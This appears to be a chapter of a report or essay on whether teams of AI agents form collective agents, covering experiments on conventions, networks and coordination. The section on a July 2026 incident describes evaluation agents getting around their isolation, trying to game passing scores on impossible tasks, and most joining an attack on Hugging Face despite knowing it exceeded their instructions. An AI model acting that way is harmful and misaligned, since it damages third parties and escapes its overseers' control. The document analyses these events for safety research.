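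A small calculation shows what proportional copying could mean over generations. Suppose all the agents in the first generation name their files in an unusual way that only 5% of new agents would choose by themselves. Each agent in the next generation copies a randomly chosen predecessor with probability *c* and otherwise follows the model's default. After *n* generations, the average share that uses the unusual names is

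0.05 + 0.95 × *c*ⁿ

| Chance of copying (*c*) | After one generation | After ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 38% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 91% |

A habit that looks secure after one handover may therefore be mostly gone after ten, so the number of handovers matters as well as the quality of each. A company that replaced its agents every day would reach the last column in under two weeks.

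The outcome is different for agents that choose the majority option more often than its share of the group, as De Marzo's more capable models did. If newcomers respond to their predecessors' habits in the same way, they can repair small losses in each generation, and a convention could last indefinitely without perfect copying. So an experiment on replacement should measure how strongly newcomers respond to a mixed record, as well as whether they follow a unanimous one.

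The way the company replaces its agents also affects what the team remembers. If it replaces one of the ten at random each week, something that only one agent knows and never shares has a 35% chance of still being in the team after ten weeks. If it replaces all ten at once, that knowledge is lost unless it is in a log. When replacement is gradual, newcomers can learn from the agents that remain, including things that nobody thought to write down.

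None of this would make the team a collective agent, because file names can survive a hundred generations without the group having a goal. To find an inherited goal, an experimenter would have to change the circumstances after the original agents had gone. Suppose the first payroll team always checked overtime by hand because the software rounded it incorrectly. If the company repairs the software and the tenth team still checks overtime by hand, it has probably inherited a habit. If the team drops the check and starts looking for underpayments elsewhere, the aim of paying people correctly better explains its behavior. The experimenter would still have to check that the new agents had not received that aim in their instructions.

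The SwarmWorld village would be a good place for such a test. Instead of leaving it empty, the researchers could put 200 new agents there and 200 more in an untouched world. They could also vary whether the newcomers ran on the same model as the builders. If agents on a different model continued the old projects and kept the same neighbourhoods, the village itself would be much of what holds the society together.

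### Hubs, chains and full connection

The shape of a network determines how many agents handle information on its way and what happens when one of them leaves. The table gives calculated figures for ten agents, assuming that an agent has a 95% chance of passing on a detail correctly each time.

| Network | Links | Longest route | Chance that a detail survives the longest route | Effect of losing one agent |
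|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 9 steps | 63% | Losing any agent except the first or last splits the team in two |
| Ring | 10 | 5 steps | 77% | The rest stay connected as a chain |
| Hub and spokes | 9 | 2 steps | 90% | Losing the hub cuts off everyone, but losing another agent cuts off nobody else |
| Full connection | 45 | 1 step | 95% | The rest stay fully connected |

Message delays add up along a chain. If each message takes an hour to arrive, news takes nine hours to travel the length of a ten-agent chain, and by then the agents may have acted on old information. In a fully connected team, every agent would have the news within an hour.

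The number of messages grows quickly under full connection, a drawback the table does not show. If every agent writes to every other in each round, ten agents exchange 90 messages and fifty exchange 2,450. Each of the fifty then has 49 messages to read before it can act, and a language model's context is limited. A hub moves most of this reading to one agent, which may then become the bottleneck.

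*The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) reports results from Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by combining information divided among them. Across more than 1,600 runs, agents running on leading models communicated actively but failed to turn what they had heard into a correct joint result. They did worse as the tasks required more coordination, and on the hardest tasks, groups of fifty or more never succeeded. These groups would have looked highly connected if judged by the number of messages they sent, so a study of integration has to check whether messages change what the recipients do.

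Coordination is also difficult when agents can interact only with nearby partners. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (2025) placed agents on a grid where they could see and communicate only over short distances. The tasks were based on animal group behavior and included surrounding prey, foraging, flocking, moving in sync, and carrying an object together. The agents managed only rudimentary coordination. Newer models may do better, but the tasks themselves cause part of the difficulty, since an agent that can see only part of the map can't know whether the other side of the prey is covered.

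The consensus experiments also had mixed results. Limiting contacts could help large groups agree in the naming game, while messages between neighbours often hindered agreement in the choice between red and blue. A sparse network may let a small area settle on an answer before other opinions disturb it, but it can also let different areas settle on different answers. SwarmWorld's neighbourhoods could have persisted for the same reason, with only a few agents carrying ideas between them.

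### Errors that travel

*The Inverse-Wisdom Law* (2026) uses a chain of three agents, a simple setting for following an error. By design, the first agent always starts with a wrong answer. The second reviews the problem and that answer, and offers a correction. The third receives the problem and both answers and decides which to submit.

The final answer therefore depends on the reviewer's ability to find the right answer and the last agent's ability to accept it. If the reviewer finds the right answer 90% of the time, and the last agent accepts a right correction 80% of the time but never solves the problem by itself, the chain is right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 80%. Improving the reviewer does little good when the last agent ignores its corrections. The last agent has the same kind of power over the answer that the Reviewer had over submissions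 in the experiment by Yang and colleagues.

Shared memory can spread an error further than a chain does. If Agent 4 records the wrong overtime rate in the log, all nine colleagues and every agent that later replaces them may read it directly. The colleagues may also repeat the rate in their own notes. A newcomer could then mistake ten notes from a single source for independent evidence, as the deciding agent did with its peers' answers in Ko's experiment. Recording where each note came from would help.

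*Instant Software Factories* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents that shared lasting artefacts developed specialised roles, while teams without a central check could pass errors on. Its design therefore combines a shared board with a gate. Some agents look for problems and post them on the board, where all the agents can see them. Others write repairs. A third group acts as the gate, reviewing the repairs and deciding which ones enter the software. The paper hypothesises that one prompt can set up a whole factory of this kind, but it has not yet tested this.

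Requiring a reviewer to approve each change would probably make a team of agents more reliable. It could also make the team look more unified than it is, because observers would see only the approved changes. Ten agents with conflicting plans can produce consistent software if a strict reviewer rejects nine of the plans. Finding out how much of the unity came from the reviewer would require examining the rejected work or replacing the reviewer with one that has different priorities.

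### What agents see of one another

Agents that exchange no messages and keep no memory can still become orderly if they can see their neighbours' states. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, treated each call to a language model like a particle in a physical material. Each particle had no name or memory, received the same question as the others, and saw only its neighbours' states.

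At first, these particles could get stuck in a poor arrangement, a problem Wang compares to a material at a temperature of zero. In physics, temperature corresponds to random movement, which lets particles leave a poor arrangement and find a better one. A language model given a rule tends to return the single most probable answer, so the group can stay in an arrangement that no particle would leave, even though a better one exists.

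Without randomness, copies that act at the same moment can also keep choosing the same task. If two copies can choose task A or B and both start on A, they notice the clash, both switch to B, and clash again. A shared log would not help if both read that A was free before either claimed it. But if each picks at random, they have a 50% chance of choosing different tasks in each round, and about a 97% chance of having done so within five rounds. Wang found that order could arise once the particles generated such randomness themselves.

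Although the particles are described as "without communication", they still have a channel, since each particle's state affects what its neighbours detect. The study also offers a way to test for anything new at the level of the group. Because a particle responds only to its surroundings, a researcher can measure that response in one particle at a time and use it to predict the behaviour of the whole collective. If the prediction is right, the order is real, but we can explain it without attributing a goal to the collective.

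The wording of the information agents receive can also matter. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) adapts the Kuramoto model, which scientists use to study how fireflies or clocks fall into step. In the standard model, each unit adjusts its pace by a fixed formula, based on how far it is ahead of or behind the others. In this version, a language model reads a description of the situation and chooses the adjustment. As the title indicates, the description determines whether the agents synchronise. Each choice changes the situation that the agents read about next, so a small effect of wording can grow or fade. Two teams whose logs describe the same situation could therefore differ in how closely they coordinate if one log lists ten separate positions and the other gives only the average.

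Limiting what agents can express may also make them act more like a collective. In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), nine agents coloured pixels on a shared canvas. The researchers then limited how many words each agent could use to describe the shared picture. An agent that could describe it within the limit could act on its description, but one that could not had to copy a neighbour's pixels. The agents' separate areas began to merge, and simple patterns spread across the canvas. The paper argues that language-model agents need a limit of this kind to behave collectively, because otherwise each can keep elaborating its own idea. That claim seems too strong, since the agents in SwarmWorld had no such rule, and the researchers had told the agents on the canvas to imitate one another. The agents also produced the patterns together without anyone planning them, which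 is weaker than sharing a purpose.

A shared world and task do not guarantee a purposeful group either. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a test in which 50 agents, apparently all running on GPT-6.1 Sol, had three hours to build a civilisation in Minecraft. Zombies killed many of them on the first night. Dying had little consequence in the game, but the agents became cautious and abandoned many ambitious projects. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to look after one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat.

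Those four agents responded to one another and even created a stable role, but it would have been hard to predict what they did next by thinking of them as "a group trying to build a thriving civilisation". In a later combat game, teams of GPT agents beat teams of Claude agents six times in seven. The researchers thought the GPT agents acted more like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader but made decisions fairly democratically. The teams differed in both their underlying models and their organisation, so the score can't show which difference explains the wins.

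## Observations of agent systems in use

Real systems can run hundreds of agents for days, and the agents can organise themselves in ways that no experimenter thought to test. But these systems usually differ in several design choices at once and rarely have a comparison group, so it is hard to tell which choice produced which effect.

The largest documented case began on 8 July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but the isolation failed. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed independent account.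 Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

The main board began with one agent asking for help. It had correctly concluded that its task was impossible. Mistakes in the benchmark had made many of the tasks impossible, roughly 30% to 40% by its creators' estimate. Agents with impossible tasks shared the aim of getting a passing score anyway, preferably by a method that would work for all of them. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

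About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task as its founder discovered it. This agent had a much larger budget and could run for longer, so the founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The successor soon began organising other agents. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned, and it sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the successor.

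But the successor was never in charge of the whole board. It sent about 20% of all assignments on 9 July but only about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents with identical tasks formed their own small teams, and during the attack many agents specialised in what they called "lanes".

They also developed rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. Once, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked at how another agent had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the rules less carefully. One announced a risky action and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto,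 and another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

Some conventions had more than one inventor. On 9 July, an agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Five hours later a different agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, set up its own, which did attract messages. Later that day, at least one agent deliberately copied the pattern from a mailbox it had seen. An observer who saw only the finished system of mailboxes might have attributed all of it to copying, but it arose partly because instances of the same model had the same idea independently.

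The agents also had to work out who was who, because anyone could post under any name. They chose their own names, which usually referred to one consistent agent. Stable identities mattered to these agents because a veto or a hold is useless if nobody knows who issued it. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and had sent 429 signed messages. One agent that adopted the scheme planned to use it only for high-stakes approvals, and at least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

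### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the board's experiments could ruin the experimenter's task or end its run. Others produced information only after the experimenter had finished, so only agents that were still running could use it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably have missed even with a very long run. This is good evidence of a capability that no member had alone.

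Coordinators appointed "recruiters" to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chance of a passing score. One of these still had a very large budget and worried about wasting it, but others urged it to go ahead. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," it concluded. "Sacrifice rational." Another agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A colleague argued that the result would save hundreds of others and pressed the agent to keep its promise, which it apparently did.

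But some agents put their own task first. One agent was the first to propose a certain kind of experiment and prepared to run a version of it. It cancelled the experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its own score too high for the benefit. By then, several other agents had tried the idea on themselves.

The attack met little resistance. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% joined. Many knew that it was outside their instructions. One noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. War on the Rocks' *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* refers to several refusals without giving a number. Another agent took part but decided not to shut down or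 delete any of Hugging Face's machines. A third asked on the board for permission to email a stranger about access to a dataset, and accepted another agent's veto on ethical grounds.

A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six in which an agent considered telling a person, and none in which an agent did so.

### One agent or many

Some observers see a swarm of this kind as a single actor. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares swarms to bees, which work for the benefit of the hive and "may even be better viewed as having one single mind". Under the behavioural definition of a collective agent, we can assess this view by asking what one agent would have done if it had controlled everyone on the board and wanted passing scores for the impossible tasks.

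| What a single agent would do | What the group did | An explanation without a group goal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the members with least to lose | Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget | Those agents had little reason to refuse |
| Move effort to a promising new opening | On 11 July, the share of agents in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% | Each agent wanted the same information, or followed the crowd |
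| Avoid duplicated work | Agents used owners, lanes and holds, with mixed success | Each agent saved itself effort |
| Keep its knowledge when a member stops | The founder handed its notes to a successor | The model had a habit of helping other agents |

The description of a single agent fits fairly well, but every row also has a simpler explanation. A forum comment on *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that there was no group dynamic and that each agent cared more about reaching its goal than about avoiding harm. The agents' stated reasons for joining partly support this. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 said they wanted information about how their work would be scored, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An AI system classified these reasons, and the investigators did not have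 time to check the results carefully.

But self-interest does not explain why some agents took risks for information that they knew would arrive after their own run had ended. One of them called this "altruistic", according to the investigators' paraphrase, and another wrote, "We should obey collective." Thinking about what the group needed helps an observer most in these cases.

The sudden move to Hugging Face is harder to interpret. It resembles a single agent changing its plan, but it also resembles the majority-following that De Marzo's group measured, in which a group can swing to one option without any purpose. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something useful. A careful planner might have kept more of them on other projects.

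The refusals are weak evidence against collective agency. A company remains an agent when an employee resigns in protest, and one refusal among hundreds barely affects a prediction of what the group will do. The bargaining and pressure are harder to reconcile with the single-mind view because they show that the agents still had separate interests, but the members of a collective agent don't have to want the same thing.

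Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers to run on, which they might have done if they had aimed to survive a shutdown. This is evidence against a goal of self-preservation, but a group can be a collective agent without one. A film crew, for example, pursues a goal for three months and then disbands.

The group showed some ability to outlast its members. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity fell sharply, but the remaining agents returned to an earlier project, and a new coordinator was active the next day. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and took up the practice of signing messages. The loss of the coordinators does not fully explain the drop in activity, since much of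 the workforce stopped with them and Hugging Face shut the rest out on 13 July.

Matija Franklin, a Google DeepMind researcher who works on the safety of AI agents, is interested in List's theory of group agency. In *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), he tells List that multi-agent systems can form an entity "more competent than any single agent". The July agents seem to have done so, but greater competence does not show whether the entity has a goal. Andrea Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game studies, thinks the July incident revealed a new capacity for organised action but no new subject. He argues in *AI: the swarm is here* that the agents needed no commander with a complete picture because useful information could persist and travel. He is partly denying that the swarm was conscious, but the behavioural definition does not require consciousness.

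The group probably behaved like a single agent for a few days, but only in pursuing one narrow aim. A good test would have been to announce halfway through that the impossible tasks no longer counted. A single agent that wanted passing scores would then have dropped the attack. If the group had carried on, momentum or habit would explain its behaviour better than the goal.

The evidence also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and estimate that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. There was too much material for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had run about 5% of the agents in the incident. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Almost all their transcripts are from agents that used the board, so they can't show why tens of thousands of others did not. And because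 the agents never found the general method they were looking for, the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

### Training as a rival explanation

Before the July evaluation, OpenAI accidentally tested whether agents would set up message boards without an earlier example to follow. Agents in earlier runs had been leaving one another messages, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using with an empty one. By the evening of 8 July, newly launched agents had started two separate boards, and the founder of the main one did not know about the other. The new agents could not have learned to do this from the earlier agents' messages. OpenAI researchers also told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create such boards since at least May. The tendency therefore seems to have come from the model itself.

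A likely source is training. In interviews summarised by the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools for sending messages and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. Brown called this behaviour very difficult to train. Earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone, so messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning, and they seemed to prefer working by themselves.

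The possible effects of training make it very hard to learn about design choices from the July incident. For five days, agents shared notes, accepted assignments and helped strangers. The system's design could explain this behavior, but a model trained to behave this way might do so in almost any system that allowed it. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training could explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions. This question was outside the investigation's scope.

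Training can also change the design itself. OpenAI chose the models and the budgets, but the agents made their shared memory, their names and most of their channels themselves. If agents trained to cooperate tend to build these things, researchers will find shared memory and unity together even when the training caused both. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to run two versions of a model, one trained alone and one trained with others, each with and without a shared board. If only the version trained with others became more unified with a board, the board would matter only in combination with that training.

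The effect of using a single model is also hard to isolate. About 95% of the agents in the incident ran on one unreleased research model, which OpenAI described as highly persistent. The investigators noticed that agents often understood one another's extremely short messages immediately, perhaps because they were instances of the same or similar models. That would be an advantage of using one model, but no group of different models faced the same situation for comparison. The model's persistence might also explain why agents kept trying long after they had decided that their tasks were impossible.

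The results may also mean that older experiments underestimate what agents can do together. Most of the models in those experiments came from a time when, according to Brown, no method of getting agents to cooperate had worked very well. A group of such models might fail to become a unit no matter how its developer arranged the memory and communication channels.

The AI Village is a useful contrast because its organisers provide much of what the July agents had to build. Its agents run on different models and work towards a common goal, each with its own computer and memory file, and they talk in a group chat. Asterisk's account of their handover notes suggests that agents other than OpenAI's also leave messages for their successors. But the village has the same confound whenever a new model replaces a retired one, because the two differ in both memory and training. Starting the new model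 both with and without its predecessor's memory file would show how much of a lasting habit comes from the file.

### What companies gain from swarms

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. However, Brown gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit and attributed the success mainly to a very powerful model. He had no evidence that 10,000 agents were necessary, and 1,000 might have done nearly as well.

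Adding agents often buys speed more than ability. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic found that the largest improvement for Claude Opus 5.5 came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did much better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up if they had longer. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, describes such returns with a number that economists use for human teams, *λ*. In the usual form of the model, *N* agents work *N*^*λ* times as fast as one. Ord estimates that *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running on GPT-5.6 Sol:

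| Agents | Speed if *λ* = 0.5 | Speed if *λ* = 0.7 | Speed if *λ* = 1 (no losses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 25 times | 100 times |

A study by Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley, gives some evidence that teams of agents can do more than save time. On certain benchmarks, teams scored higher than single agents that had plenty of time and resources, and one task was completed only by a team.

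These figures matter here mainly because they give developers a reason to keep training agents to cooperate, whether or not anyone wants the system to behave as a single agent. None of them measures collective agency.

### Safer agents or a safer environment

If cooperation comes partly from training, developers could train models to refuse to cooperate in harmful projects. Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that this is essential but not enough. They define unruly swarms as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that developers cannot predict by aligning each agent separately.

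Bariach and Law illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats. A radio message reports whales in the area, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten keep going and return with a full catch. Next time, some of the 90 may ignore the warning, because the boats that ignored it did better. Laws, fines and reputations discourage human fishers from doing this, but AI agents mostly lack such deterrents. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people escape constant conflict by accepting a common authority, without having to become better people first. Bariach and Law want developers to invest as much in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact as in the agents themselves.

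A swarm can be unruly without being a collective agent. The fishing fleet has no goal of its own, and each captain responds to what the others gain, like the agents in Jørgensen's example that exhaust a shared resource. A safer environment could therefore be valuable even if no multi-agent system ever became a single agent.

The July incident is the strongest objection. OpenAI's safeguards included an environment meant to keep the agents apart, and the agents got around it. More than half of those that used the board then joined an attack that many knew was outside their task. If most had reacted like the one agent that refused, the same board would have led to far less damage. On this view, a capable agent willing to break the rules will treat the environment as another obstacle, so aligning the individual agents has to come first. The forum comment about the attackers makes essentially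 this argument.

The objection is strong for a group that one company has trained, but the same incident also shows why the environment matters. The agent that refused had no effect on the others. Some agents that considered reporting a problem saw no way to reach a person, although none looked for one, and others treated the board as the proper authority. The veto on emailing a stranger worked because the agents had a custom of asking for consent. A channel to a human supervisor might have changed what a few agents did, and a few early reports could have stopped the attack. The agents would still need better training to use the channel.

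A company also can't train agents that belong to somebody else. An agent that has learned to help its peers might be led to work against its own user by an agent pretending to be a peer. The fishing-boat argument is strongest in this case, but it is also least clear who could act as the common authority. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide power among several institutions, as markets do. If he is right about the platforms, a company could thoroughly shape the environment of its own payroll agents and still have little influence over what happens when they negotiate with a bank's agents.
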